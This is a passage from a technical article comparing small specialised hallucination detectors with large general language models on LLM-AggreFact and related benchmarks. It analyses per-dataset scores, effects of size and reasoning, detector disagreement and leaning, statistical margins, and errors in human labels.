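Every row of the table except the first can be ranked together, because those scores cover all eleven datasets of the full test portion and use a fixed threshold. ThinknCheck's 78.1% and FactCG's 77.2% are not comparable with these, since ThinknCheck was trained on the development portion and Lei and colleagues tuned FactCG's threshold for each dataset.

Prompts also affect the comparison, though less visibly. A specialised detector has an input format fixed by its developers, while a general model's score depends on how the question is phrased. In their preprint, Bergeron and colleagues copied most scores from the leaderboard but ran several Qwen3 models themselves, with their own prompt and with reasoning switched on. Qwen3-32B, a general model not trained as a detector, scored 77.6%, just above Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Nobody gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet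 or GPT-4o the same prompt, so part of Qwen3-32B's lead over them may come from the wording.

The makers of small detectors often run the tests themselves. Tang and colleagues built and tested MiniCheck, and Bergeron and colleagues did the same with HalluGuard. The MiniCheck researchers also maintain the leaderboard, and they invite developers to evaluate their own models with a shared program and send in the results. Hobbs and Hinson sell the product that ranks first in their comparison. The test data are public and others can repeat most of the runs, so the makers' involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong. But makers choose which version to submit and can try several prompts first, while the large general models in these tables are usually tested once, by someone with no stake in their success.

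### Dataset by dataset

Two models can have the same average over eleven datasets but do well on different ones. The next table compares three small detectors with larger models from about the same time. Reader C's figures come from 272 claims per dataset, and Hobbs and Hinson treat gaps of two or three points on one dataset as noise.

| Dataset | MiniCheck (0.77 billion) | GPT-4 | Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nimble-v4 (9 billion) | Clef (27 billion) | Reader C (sample) |
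|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 69.9 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 74.3 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 75.1 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 73.6 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| WiCE | 72.2 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| REVEAL | 86.2 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
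| ClaimVerify | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 76.1 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.7 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| ExpertQA | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 60.3 |
| LFQA | 85.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| RAGTruth | – | – | 84.0 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 87.3 | 88.6 |

MiniCheck nearly ties with GPT-4 overall, but their scores differ widely on some datasets. MiniCheck scored seven points higher on ClaimVerify, where the claims come from generative search engines' answers, but eight points lower on WiCE, where people wrote the claims for Wikipedia, and five points lower on FactCheck-GPT. In all, it beat GPT-4 on four datasets and lost on six. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by only 0.2 points on average, but the small model is 5.3 points ahead on WiCE and 6.3 points behind on TofuEval-MeetB, which covers council meetings.

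Small detectors are no longer weak on WiCE. Their scores rose from 72.2% to 83.0% and then to 85.1%, which is higher than Reader C's score. The dataset is small, but a 13-point improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Small detectors have more trouble with council meetings. None of those above has reached 80% on TofuEval-MeetB, and neither has Granite Guardian, at 78.6%. Most of the stronger large models score between 80% and 85%, including several general ones not trained for this task. But small detectors do well on the broadcast interviews in TofuEval-MediaS, where Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores 76.0%, higher than all six current leaders. Those interviews are conversations too, so it's unclear whether the meetings are difficult because they are long, many-sided conversations.

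Nimble-v4's deficit comes almost entirely from two datasets. On ClaimVerify it scores 71.4%, while the five systems ahead of it score between 75.8% and 78.6%. On LFQA, which contains long answers to everyday questions, it scores 82.7%, compared with 87.9% to 89.2% for the other five. Over the other nine datasets it averages 77.9%, about the same as Clef and Decider (both 78.0%) and slightly above Jev (77.7%) and d1-ultra (77.6%). Only nimble-v4-max, at 78.8%, is clearly ahead on those nine.

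Small size can't fully explain those two weak results for nimble-v4, because older and smaller detectors did better on both datasets. The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck has less than a tenth of nimble-v4's parameters and beats it by 3.2 points on ClaimVerify and 2.5 on LFQA. The RoBERTa version, with 355 million parameters, scored 77.4% on ClaimVerify in 2024, more than every current leader except Clef. Something in nimble-v4's training probably left it less suited to sentences from long answers, and a future small model could avoid that.

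On AggreFact-CNN, the smallest detectors have the best published scores of any single model. FactCG's DeBERTa version scores 70.1% and MiniCheck 69.9%, while the six systems with the highest averages score between 63.9% and 67.8%. However, Reader C scored 75.0% on the sampled claims. These multi-sentence summaries are often correct apart from one detail, and the frontier model seems better at finding it, though the dataset has too few unsupported claims to be sure.

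Small detectors match large ones on ExpertQA because none of them does well. Every detector in the table scores between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing.

### Other benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact mostly tests whether a document supports a single sentence. Small detectors look weaker in tests of whether a whole answer is right. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared five methods on six collections of questions, retrieved texts and model answers. Three of the methods were trained models: Vectara's HHEM 2.1, which scores consistency with the text; the 70-billion-parameter version of Patronus AI's Lynx; and Prometheus 2, which combines eight networks of seven billion parameters each. The other two used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, whose size is undisclosed. One simply prompted it to rate the answer from 1 to 5. The other, Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), combines the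 model's assessment of an answer with its probabilities and a check on whether repeated attempts agree.

| Collection | Material | Most accurate methods |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Complex questions about financial reports | TLM and the plain gpt-4o-mini judge |
| FinanceBench | Direct questions about company filings | TLM and the plain judge |
| ELI5 | Simplified explanations | Prometheus and TLM, neither very accurate |
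| PubmedQA | Abstracts of medical papers | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and the plain judge |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on Wikipedia passages | TLM, then the plain judge |

HHEM, the only clearly small detector of the five, was not among the best on any collection. On DROP, Sardana found none of the trained models very useful. One DROP question asks which of two American football teams scored fewer points in the first half, so a detector has to find the scores, add them up and compare the totals. Gpt-4o-mini could evidently do more of this than HHEM. But on LLM-AggreFact, gpt-4o-mini scores 74.0%, lower than any of the small detectors from Bespoke Labs, IBM or Bergeron and colleagues.

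Sardana counted an answer as bad if it was incorrect for any reason, while HHEM only measures whether the answer is consistent with the retrieved text. Some answers fail both tests. In one ELI5 example, the text explains that nitrogen-fixing bacteria form nodules on the roots of leguminous plants, but the answer says "corn and wheat". A good support detector should catch that error. But an answer can also be consistent with the text and still fail to answer the question, which HHEM does not measure.

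The study's code is in a Cleanlab repository, and Cleanlab's own product, TLM, ranks first or near the top on every collection, so TLM's results deserve some caution. The plain judge's advantage over HHEM on financial questions is easier to trust because Cleanlab has little to gain from it.

Lynx could be compared on only two of the six collections, because its training data included the other four. According to Bergeron and colleagues, the 2024 paper that introduced Lynx reported that it outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Sardana found the eight-billion-parameter version weaker than the 70-billion-parameter one and tested only the larger one in full. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used the large Lynx to screen 2,989 medical answers. It caught nearly all the hallucinations, but only 36% to 57% of the answers it flagged,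 depending on the set-up, contained one. Many of the others were incomplete answers or refusals to answer. The researchers had also tried a larger general model, gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, but rejected it because it made the same kind of mistake. They had GPT-5 recheck every answer that Lynx flagged.

General models did better in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which compared five kinds of detector on four collections of answers based on supplied texts. Asking a language model for a verdict often worked about as well as methods trained on labelled examples. Training helped most on RAGTruth, which is also part of LLM-AggreFact, the usual benchmark. Small detectors may therefore look better on that benchmark than they would on less familiar material.

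A comparison can also favor a detector because its makers built the test. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of 93.5% and 93.7% for two trained detectors, compared with 90.0% for GPT-4o, 89.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 87.3% for OpenAI's o3. The Llama-based detector beat GPT-4o because it caught more of the unsupported texts (98% versus 88%), though it passed slightly fewer of the correct ones (89% versus 92%). The same researchers designed the detectors and the benchmark, so training probably prepared the detectors for the kinds of error in the test.

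A frontier model had a clearer lead in a broader test. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a method by Onofri and Di Pietro that combines the verdicts of ten models with four to nine billion parameters each, using weights learned from labelled examples. On eight benchmarks that test whether text is faithful to its source, the combined models scored about 2.9 points lower than a single frontier model.

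## How much does model size matter by itself?

A small detector and a frontier model differ in training data, design and prompts as well as size. Comparing models from one family removes many of these differences. The scores below, listed in a preprint by Bergeron and colleagues, are for general models that were not specially trained as detectors.

| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
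| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 77.6% |

The Llama scores come from the leaderboard, while the Qwen3 models ran with a different prompt and reasoning switched on, so scores are comparable only within each family.

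In the middle of the range, size helps at a fairly steady rate. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 4.8 points for Llama (about 1.5 per doubling), and going from 4 to 32 billion adds 3.8 for Qwen3 (about 1.3 per doubling). The gains stop above 70 billion, where Llama-3.1-405B scores 0.7 points lower than the 70-billion model despite being nearly six times as large. A drop that small probably means little, since the three Llama versions with 70 billion parameters (3, 3.1 and 3.3) range from 73.7% to 75.1%.

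### Why the smallest models score at or below chance

In both families, the second-smallest model scores far higher than the smallest, but the gap probably doesn't reflect better judgement. Llama-3.2-1B scores between 49.7% and 50.9% on all eleven datasets, which is too consistent for random guessing. Guessing would typically give a score about three points away from 50% on AggreFact-CNN or WiCE, because these datasets have so few claims with one of the two labels. The model most likely gave the same answer almost every time, or gave answers that the scoring program counted as the same label.

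Qwen3-0.6B scores only 14.9% on RAGTruth, probably because many of its answers didn't follow the required output format. Bergeron and colleagues count any such answer as wrong. They state this rule only for HalluGuard, but they gave the Qwen3 models the same prompt and presumably scored them the same way. If every answer had been readable, reversing the labels would give 85.1%, better than HalluGuard, and a model that good at recognising supported claims is unlikely to systematically give the wrong label.

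If unreadable answers are equally common for supported and unsupported claims, then

score = share of readable answers × balanced accuracy on the readable answers

If Qwen3-0.6B was right about three quarters of the time when its answer was readable, its overall score of 35.0% would mean that about 47% of its answers were readable. On RAGTruth, the share would be about 20%. Its scores by dataset fit this explanation. It reached 81.1% on REVEAL and 69.4% on FactCheck-GPT, where documents average about 100 words, but no more than 43.4% on any other dataset. Longer documents may have made it fail to follow the answer format more often, though nobody has published a count of its unreadable answers.

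Its written justifications were also much too good to explain such a poor score. GPT-4o rated their consistency on RAGTruth at 3.58 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for Qwen3-32B's.

These two low scores therefore don't show the best that networks of that size can do. MiniCheck's RoBERTa version is smaller than both models and scores above 70%. It outputs only a number, so it can't make formatting errors.

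### Training compared with size

Training can outweigh a large difference in size. Tang and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that scored 61.0%, only about one point more than their 770-million-parameter model trained on entailment examples alone. Fourteen times as many parameters therefore added very little, although the two models were trained on different entailment datasets. Adding the manufactured examples raised the smaller model's score to 74.7%, though part of that gain came from the threshold.

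HalluGuard's training added only 1.9 points to Qwen3-4B's score in the preprint, probably because the model could already do most of the task from a prompt. That gain still closed half of the 3.8-point gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which supplied the preferred answers for the training, though it was very uneven.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | HalluGuard (4 billion) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 68.9 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
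| ClaimVerify | 64.8 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| LFQA | 81.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 77.4 | 77.0 | 82.2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 73.8 | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 64.9 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| All eleven | 73.8 | 75.7 | 77.6 |

On the first three datasets, HalluGuard caught up with a model eight times its size. On the last three, which all consist of summaries, its performance stayed the same or got worse. These three account for about four fifths of its remaining gap with the larger model.

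The training examples may be the cause. The contradictions were generated with a prompt for claims that were "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read". A summary of a news article often has one wrong detail among several correct sentences, and someone reading quickly would miss it. A model trained on obvious contradictions might not learn to look for such details, but Bergeron and colleagues did not test this. If this is the cause, training on harder examples could help without a larger model.

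IBM's detectors also improved without growing. According to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* (2025), version 3.1 scored 70.9% and version 3.3 scored 76.1% without reasoning, both with eight billion parameters. This 5.2-point gain is slightly larger than Llama's gain from growing almost ninefold. More than half of it came from the two AggreFact datasets of news summaries, including a rise from 57.0% to 73.8% on AggreFact-XSum. The versions probably differ in both their underlying general model and their training as detectors, so the gain can't be credited to either one. A newer underlying model doesn't guarantee a higher score. Version 4.1, built on the later Granite 4.1, scores 76.0% without reasoning, according to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*.

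Models with seven to nine billion parameters now score from 70.3% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B to 77.8% for nimble-v4. This 7.5-point spread is wider than the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and any larger Llama.

### Where the larger model gains

Bespoke Labs makes two specialised models, nimble-v4 with nine billion parameters and nimble-v4-max with 27 billion. The larger one scores 1.7 points higher on average, or about 1.1 points for each doubling in size. This difference measures the effect of size alone only if Bespoke Labs trained both models in the same way.

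The leaderboard gives no margin of error for the gap. Hobbs and Hinson calculated a 95% interval of 0.80 to 2.53 points for a similar gap, the 1.66 points between their product and Reader A. If the uncertainty is similar here, the larger Nimble model is better, but its advantage could be less than one point or more than two.

The table shows how many points the larger model gained on each dataset in three families.

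| Dataset | Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | Qwen3, 4 to 32 billion | Nimble, 9 to 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimVerify | +3.8 | +8.5 | +4.5 |
| LFQA | +6.3 | +4.0 | +6.3 |
| WiCE | +1.9 | +11.7 | +2.0 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | +5.5 | +4.8 | +2.7 |
| RAGTruth | +9.4 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| AggreFact-CNN | +11.0 | +4.2 | −0.2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | +4.0 | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| FactCheck-GPT | +6.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
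| TofuEval-MediaS | +1.8 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| REVEAL | +2.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| ExpertQA | +0.7 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| Average | +4.8 | +3.8 | +1.7 |

ClaimVerify and LFQA supply 58% of Nimble's total gain. Both contain sentences from long answers, and ClaimVerify pairs its sentences with long web pages. In LFQA, models wrote the answers after receiving either retrieved documents or random ones. An answer written from a random document probably relies heavily on what the model learned in training, so it may contain many sentences that are true but not supported by the document.

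A larger model might be better at finding evidence in a long page, or at separating what the document supports from what merely sounds right. Both explanations are conjecture, and the WiCE results weaken the first. The larger Nimble model gained only two points on WiCE, even though WiCE documents are nearly as long as those in ClaimVerify.

The other families gained most on different pairs of datasets, Llama on AggreFact-CNN and RAGTruth, and Qwen3 on WiCE and ClaimVerify. Larger models did better on ClaimVerify and LFQA in all three families, so size seems to help with long answers, but it isn't the only thing that helps. Granite Guardian 4.1, with eight billion parameters and no reasoning, scores 75.7% on ClaimVerify and 88.3% on LFQA, almost the same as nimble-v4-max (75.9% and 89.0%). If nimble-v4 did as well as Granite Guardian on these two datasets, its average deficit would shrink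 from 1.7 points to 0.8.

### Other size comparisons from 2026

Two studies from 2026 varied the size of the checking model on tasks close to hallucination detection. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined systems that split an answer into single facts, score each fact and delete those below a threshold. They set the threshold on separate labelled examples so that everything left in an answer should be correct in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. To score the facts, they prompted general models, including Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion and SmolLM2 models with 0.135 to 1.7 billion.

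Larger Llama models scored facts better than smaller ones, but larger Qwen3 and SmolLM2 models did not consistently do so. Small entailment models matched or beat the prompted models with less than a hundredth of the computation.

This result is surprising because entailment models did so badly on LLM-AggreFact. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Each claim was a single fact, and the study used labelled examples to set the threshold, which removed two of the main problems that entailment models had on the benchmark. The study also used a commercial model, gpt-5-nano, to label the facts, though it checked these against human labels, and some of its material was competition mathematics. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how well small models judge whether a document supports a claim than about which parts of a checking system need a large model.

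The other study, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), tested whether evaluation methods give lower scores as answers become less accurate. Model size had almost no effect on the results of a method that checks factual correctness in several steps. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade answers, changed its scores only slightly in response to the added errors and often penalised correct answers. The researchers do not rule out that a larger model helps when the rest of the method stays the same, as the Llama and Qwen3 scores suggest.

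### Does reasoning make up for small size?

A small model can also use more computation on each claim by writing out its reasoning before it answers. The effect varies widely between the detectors that researchers have tested with and without this step.

| Detector | Parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 67.6% | 75.7% |
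| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | 76.0% | 76.4% |

The models differ not only in size but also in how well their developers prepared them to answer directly, so these results don't establish that reasoning matters more for smaller models. HalluGuard had no training in answering without reasoning. IBM built Granite Guardian to work with or without reasoning, and reasoning adds just 0.4 points to its score.

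Even that gain may not be real. Reasoning raised version 3.3's score on WiCE by 5.3 points and lowered its score on TofuEval-MeetB by 2.6, but in version 4.1 it lowered the WiCE score by 1.6 and raised the TofuEval-MeetB score by 2.8. These reversals look more like noise than a benefit from reasoning. On TRUE, another collection of tests for faithfulness to a source, version 3.3 scored slightly lower with reasoning (77.3%) than without it (77.7%).

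ThinknCheck's large gain may also overstate the benefit of reasoning. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the answer-only version had a balanced accuracy of 21.7%, compared with 64.7% for the version that reasons. Rao and colleagues take this as confirmation that reasoning helps a model handle new material. But 21.7%, like Qwen3-0.6B's score, is far below chance for a yes-or-no question, so unreadable answers may again explain part of the gap. If such answers also lowered the answer-only version's score on LLM-AggreFact, the benefit of reasoning there is smaller than 20.6 points.

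What the model learns to write also matters. Rao and colleagues took a model trained on worked examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the right format and label. It still had to write its reasoning first, but it scored 74.2%, below the 78.1% of the version trained on worked examples alone. The researchers inspected its answers and found that it had become more likely to accept claims that reused the document's wording. Reasoning did not enable the model to do arithmetic either. On claims made from school mathematics problems, ThinknCheck scored 52.2% with reasoning and 49.4% without, where guessing scores 50%.

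A larger model keeps its advantage when both models reason. In tests by Bergeron and colleagues, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B both wrote out their reasoning, and the larger one led by 3.8 points. But a small model that reasons may match a much larger one that does less reasoning per claim. Qwen3-4B scored 73.8%, close to Llama-3.1-405B's 74.4%, although the prompts and model families differ.

This adds text to every check, which uses up part of the saving from a small model. Newer methods are designed to keep that text short. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* reports that guiding a model through the check used over 80% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than letting it reason freely. *RLSeek* requires quotations at every step, but they add little to the length of the reasoning.

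## What can an equal benchmark score hide?

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model of undisclosed size, have almost the same balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, 77.4% and 76.2%, but they often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared these two and three weaker detectors on the development portion of the benchmark. They split RAGTruth into its four original parts, which gave them 14 datasets, and measured how far the flagged claims overlapped:

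overlap = claims that both detectors flag ÷ claims that at least one of them flags

If two detectors each flag 100 claims and 60 of those claims are the same, the overlap is 60 ÷ 140, or 43%. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, the overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine.

Part of the low overlap arises because unsupported claims are rare in some datasets. Suppose two detectors each have a keep rate of 90% and a catch rate of 80%, and their errors are independent. If half of 1,000 claims are unsupported, their overlap is 57%. If only 100 are unsupported, it drops to 27% with the same keep and catch rates, because false alarms now make up more than half of what each detector flags. The real detectors also overlapped least on the nine datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims are unsupported. Low overlap is still a problem for developers who read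 the flagged claims to learn what their writing model gets wrong, since another detector with the same score would give them a different list.

The two detectors also make different kinds of errors. On ExpertQA they have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo has a keep rate of 68% and a catch rate of 53%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has nearly the reverse. On FactCheck-GPT, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores 77.7% and its two rates are 26 points apart, while GPT-4 Turbo scores 80% and its rates are 11 points apart.

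### Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same claims

A comparison by Do Rosario and Atef shows the same thing claim by claim, because Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled the same 495 claims. Neither company discloses its model's size. The false alarms in the table are calculated from the rates the paper reports.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, average of eleven datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
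| Misses, out of 198 unsupported claims | 46 (23.2%) | 28 (14.1%) |
| False alarms, out of 297 supported claims | 54 (18.2%) | 79 (26.6%) |
| Correct labels, out of 495 | 395 (79.8%) | 388 (78.4%) |

Jev missed almost a quarter of the unsupported claims, and Astra missed about a seventh. But Astra also raised 25 more false alarms, and its raw accuracy was slightly lower.

The sample is large enough to show a difference in misses but not to rank the two by balanced accuracy. The 95% interval for the gap in misses runs from 4.6 to 13.6 points. The interval for the gap in balanced accuracy runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's.

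The models gave different labels to 75 claims. In 59 of these cases Jev passed the claim and Astra flagged it, so most of the disagreement comes from Astra being stricter. Jev was right on 41 of the 75 and Astra on 34, but this split doesn't necessarily mean that each model has strengths the other lacks. The gap in misses is also described by Do Rosario and Atef as a difference in permissiveness, not skill. Jev's users could narrow that gap by raising the threshold, but Astra's users can only change the prompt. An operator can also run Jev first and send Astra only the claims on which Jev has low confidence.

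Both models were wrong on another 66 claims. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 22 such claims. Some of these claims are probably just hard, but when two quite different systems both contradict the human label, the label may be wrong.

CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and Atef and sells a product that includes claim verification, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The company is also a paying customer of both vendors. The two researchers published every prediction, so others can check the counts.

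### Lenient and strict detectors

Hobbs and Hinson found a similar contrast among the three commercial models in the product they sell. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a frontier model. Their real names and sizes are undisclosed.

A university team with no product in the comparison found an even wider gap. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 whole answers from RAGTruth, of which 943 contained a hallucination. Three of the six models scored within 0.2 points of one another. The table shows their keep and catch rates for whole answers rather than single claims.

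| Study | Detector | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson | Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Hobbs and Hinson | Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Hobbs and Hinson | Reader C (frontier) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Perplexity's Decider | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Jev | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol (frontier) | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% |

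Decider missed about 297 of the 943 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 55 others. GPT-6 Sol missed about 56 and wrongly flagged about 499. A newsroom that rechecks every flagged answer by hand would have to read about 700 with Decider and nearly 1,400 with GPT-6 Sol.

The frontier model is the strictest in all three of these 2026 comparisons, but they provide little evidence about the effect of size because none of the decision models is known to be small. Godbole and Jia's older results show the opposite pattern. On the broadcast interviews in TofuEval-MediaS, GPT-4 Turbo flagged too few claims and the two smallest MiniCheck models they tested flagged too many.

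Whether a detector tends to miss errors or raise false alarms also depends on the material. Reader A has a catch rate of 83% on WiCE but 47% on TofuEval-MediaS. Liu and colleagues found that Jev missed most contradictions within a single text, yet raised false alarms on 56% of responses that followed instructions correctly.

Two models with equal leaderboard averages can also perform differently when the task changes slightly. Clef and Jev score almost the same on the leaderboard's single claims from RAGTruth, at 87.3% and 87.0%. On whole RAGTruth answers, Liu and colleagues measured 68.2% for Clef and 82.5% for Jev. The prompts also differed from the leaderboard's, and the model versions may have too, so the change in task may not explain the whole gap.

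### Estimating how often a model hallucinates

Many developers use a detector to estimate how often a writing model hallucinates, and for this a detector's leaning matters more than its score. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, then

share flagged = u × catch rate + (1 − u) × (1 − keep rate)

This equals u only if misses and false alarms cancel out. According to its published rates, Reader A flags about 13% of the claims in TofuEval-MediaS, where annotators found 24% unsupported, and about 13% of those in RAGTruth, where they found 8%. Someone relying on Reader A would conclude that the two sets of text were equally reliable.

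Godbole and Jia measured such errors directly on TofuEval-MediaS, where GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck's RoBERTa version have the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, and the RoBERTa version overestimated it by 11.2. For whole summaries, which count as unsupported if any sentence is, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

Comparisons between writing models were less affected. On the datasets with enough models to compare, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20%. In these cases, the detector either found a difference where the human labels showed none or missed a difference that they did show. No detector rated the clearly worse model as better. Godbole and Jia also reduced the errors in estimated rates by tuning the threshold on some hand-labelled claims from the same material.

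### How precise are the scores?

The uncertainty of a balanced accuracy depends mostly on the rarer label. With keep rate k, catch rate c, S supported claims and U unsupported ones, its standard error is approximately

½ × √[ k(1 − k) ÷ S + c(1 − c) ÷ U ]

AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so Reader A's score there has a 95% margin of error of about six points. On RAGTruth, which has 1,269 unsupported claims, the margin is about one point. Hobbs and Hinson give an interval of 69.8% to 83.0% for their own product on AggreFact-CNN, the dataset where it has its largest lead.

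Averaging over eleven datasets narrows the interval to about two points. The top five systems on the leaderboard are within one point of each other, so their order could easily change with a different sample of claims. Hobbs and Hinson's product scored 0.37 points higher than Reader C on the claims both labelled, with an interval from −0.66 to 1.37, and Hobbs and Hinson draw no conclusion about which is better.

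Scores on smaller samples are much less stable. Four of do Rosario and Atef's 45 claims from RAGTruth are unsupported. Jev caught all four and scored 92.7%, but in an earlier run it had missed one and scored 79.0%. Across all 495 claims, seven of Jev's labels changed between the runs and its average moved by 0.8 points, more than the gap between Jev and Astra.

### Wrong and debatable labels

These margins depend on the human labels being right. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,749 claims from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. Four large models labelled each claim and gave reasons. When a model disagreed with the human label, three more model-based checks assessed its reasoning, and 344 claims passed all three. Two of the researchers then examined each of these, which took about four minutes per claim.

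They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the whole sample) and 159 ambiguous claims (9.1%). In the other 68 cases the model was wrong. One ambiguous claim depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, but the document doesn't say so, and annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a detector may use that knowledge.

Most of the corrections removed an "unsupported" label. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, because the researchers relabelled some as supported and set others aside as ambiguous. In the ExpertQA sample, it fell from 50 to 29. Detectors are therefore sometimes marked wrong on these datasets for correctly calling a claim supported.

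Wrong labels may partly explain why almost every system scores near 60% on ExpertQA, but Seo and colleagues found too few errors to explain it fully. Even if all 21 lost unsupported claims counted against a perfect detector, it would still catch 29 of 50 and score about 79%. Either many more labels are wrong, or these claims are hard for detectors to classify.

Seo and colleagues point out that the combined figure of 16% doesn't apply to the full benchmark. Before checking any labels, they had removed about 42% of the claims, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", because a model judged them unverifiable as written. They had also balanced the two labels, and they did not inspect claims on which all four models agreed with the annotators.

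### Do cleaner labels favour larger models?

Seo and colleagues scored nine models before and after the clean-up using macro-F1, the average of a detector's scores on each label. Each score combines the share of that label's cases the detector finds with how often it is right when it uses the label.

| Model | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (size undisclosed) | 76.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 |
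| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| o1 (size undisclosed) | 72.7 | 85.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 8.2 |

The small detector fell from second place to fifth. The gap by which it trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew from 2.6 points to 4.8, and it went from leading o1 by 0.7 points to trailing it by 4.2.

The cleaning method probably exaggerates this change. The researchers looked for bad labels only where a large model disagreed with the annotators, so a correction could show that a large model had been right, but rarely that a small detector had been right when it alone disagreed. They excluded the four models used in this search from the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar judgements.

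Much of the remaining gap also comes from claims outside LLM-AggreFact. On the cleaned claims from that benchmark, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 82.0, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B at 81.0 and 3.4 points behind o1, even though both larger models now had nine worked examples in their prompts. On CoverBench, a collection of complex claims about material such as financial tables, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 59.3, compared with 75.1 for o1. A near-equal score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore weak evidence that a small model will match a larger one on claims that need several steps of reasoning.

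*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal on four older datasets. In samples of 160 claims from each dataset, between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. One passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, yet the claim "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "unsupported". With corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while the AUCs of two small DeBERTa models trained on the same datasets fell from 0.93 to 0.91 and from 0.84 to 0.80.

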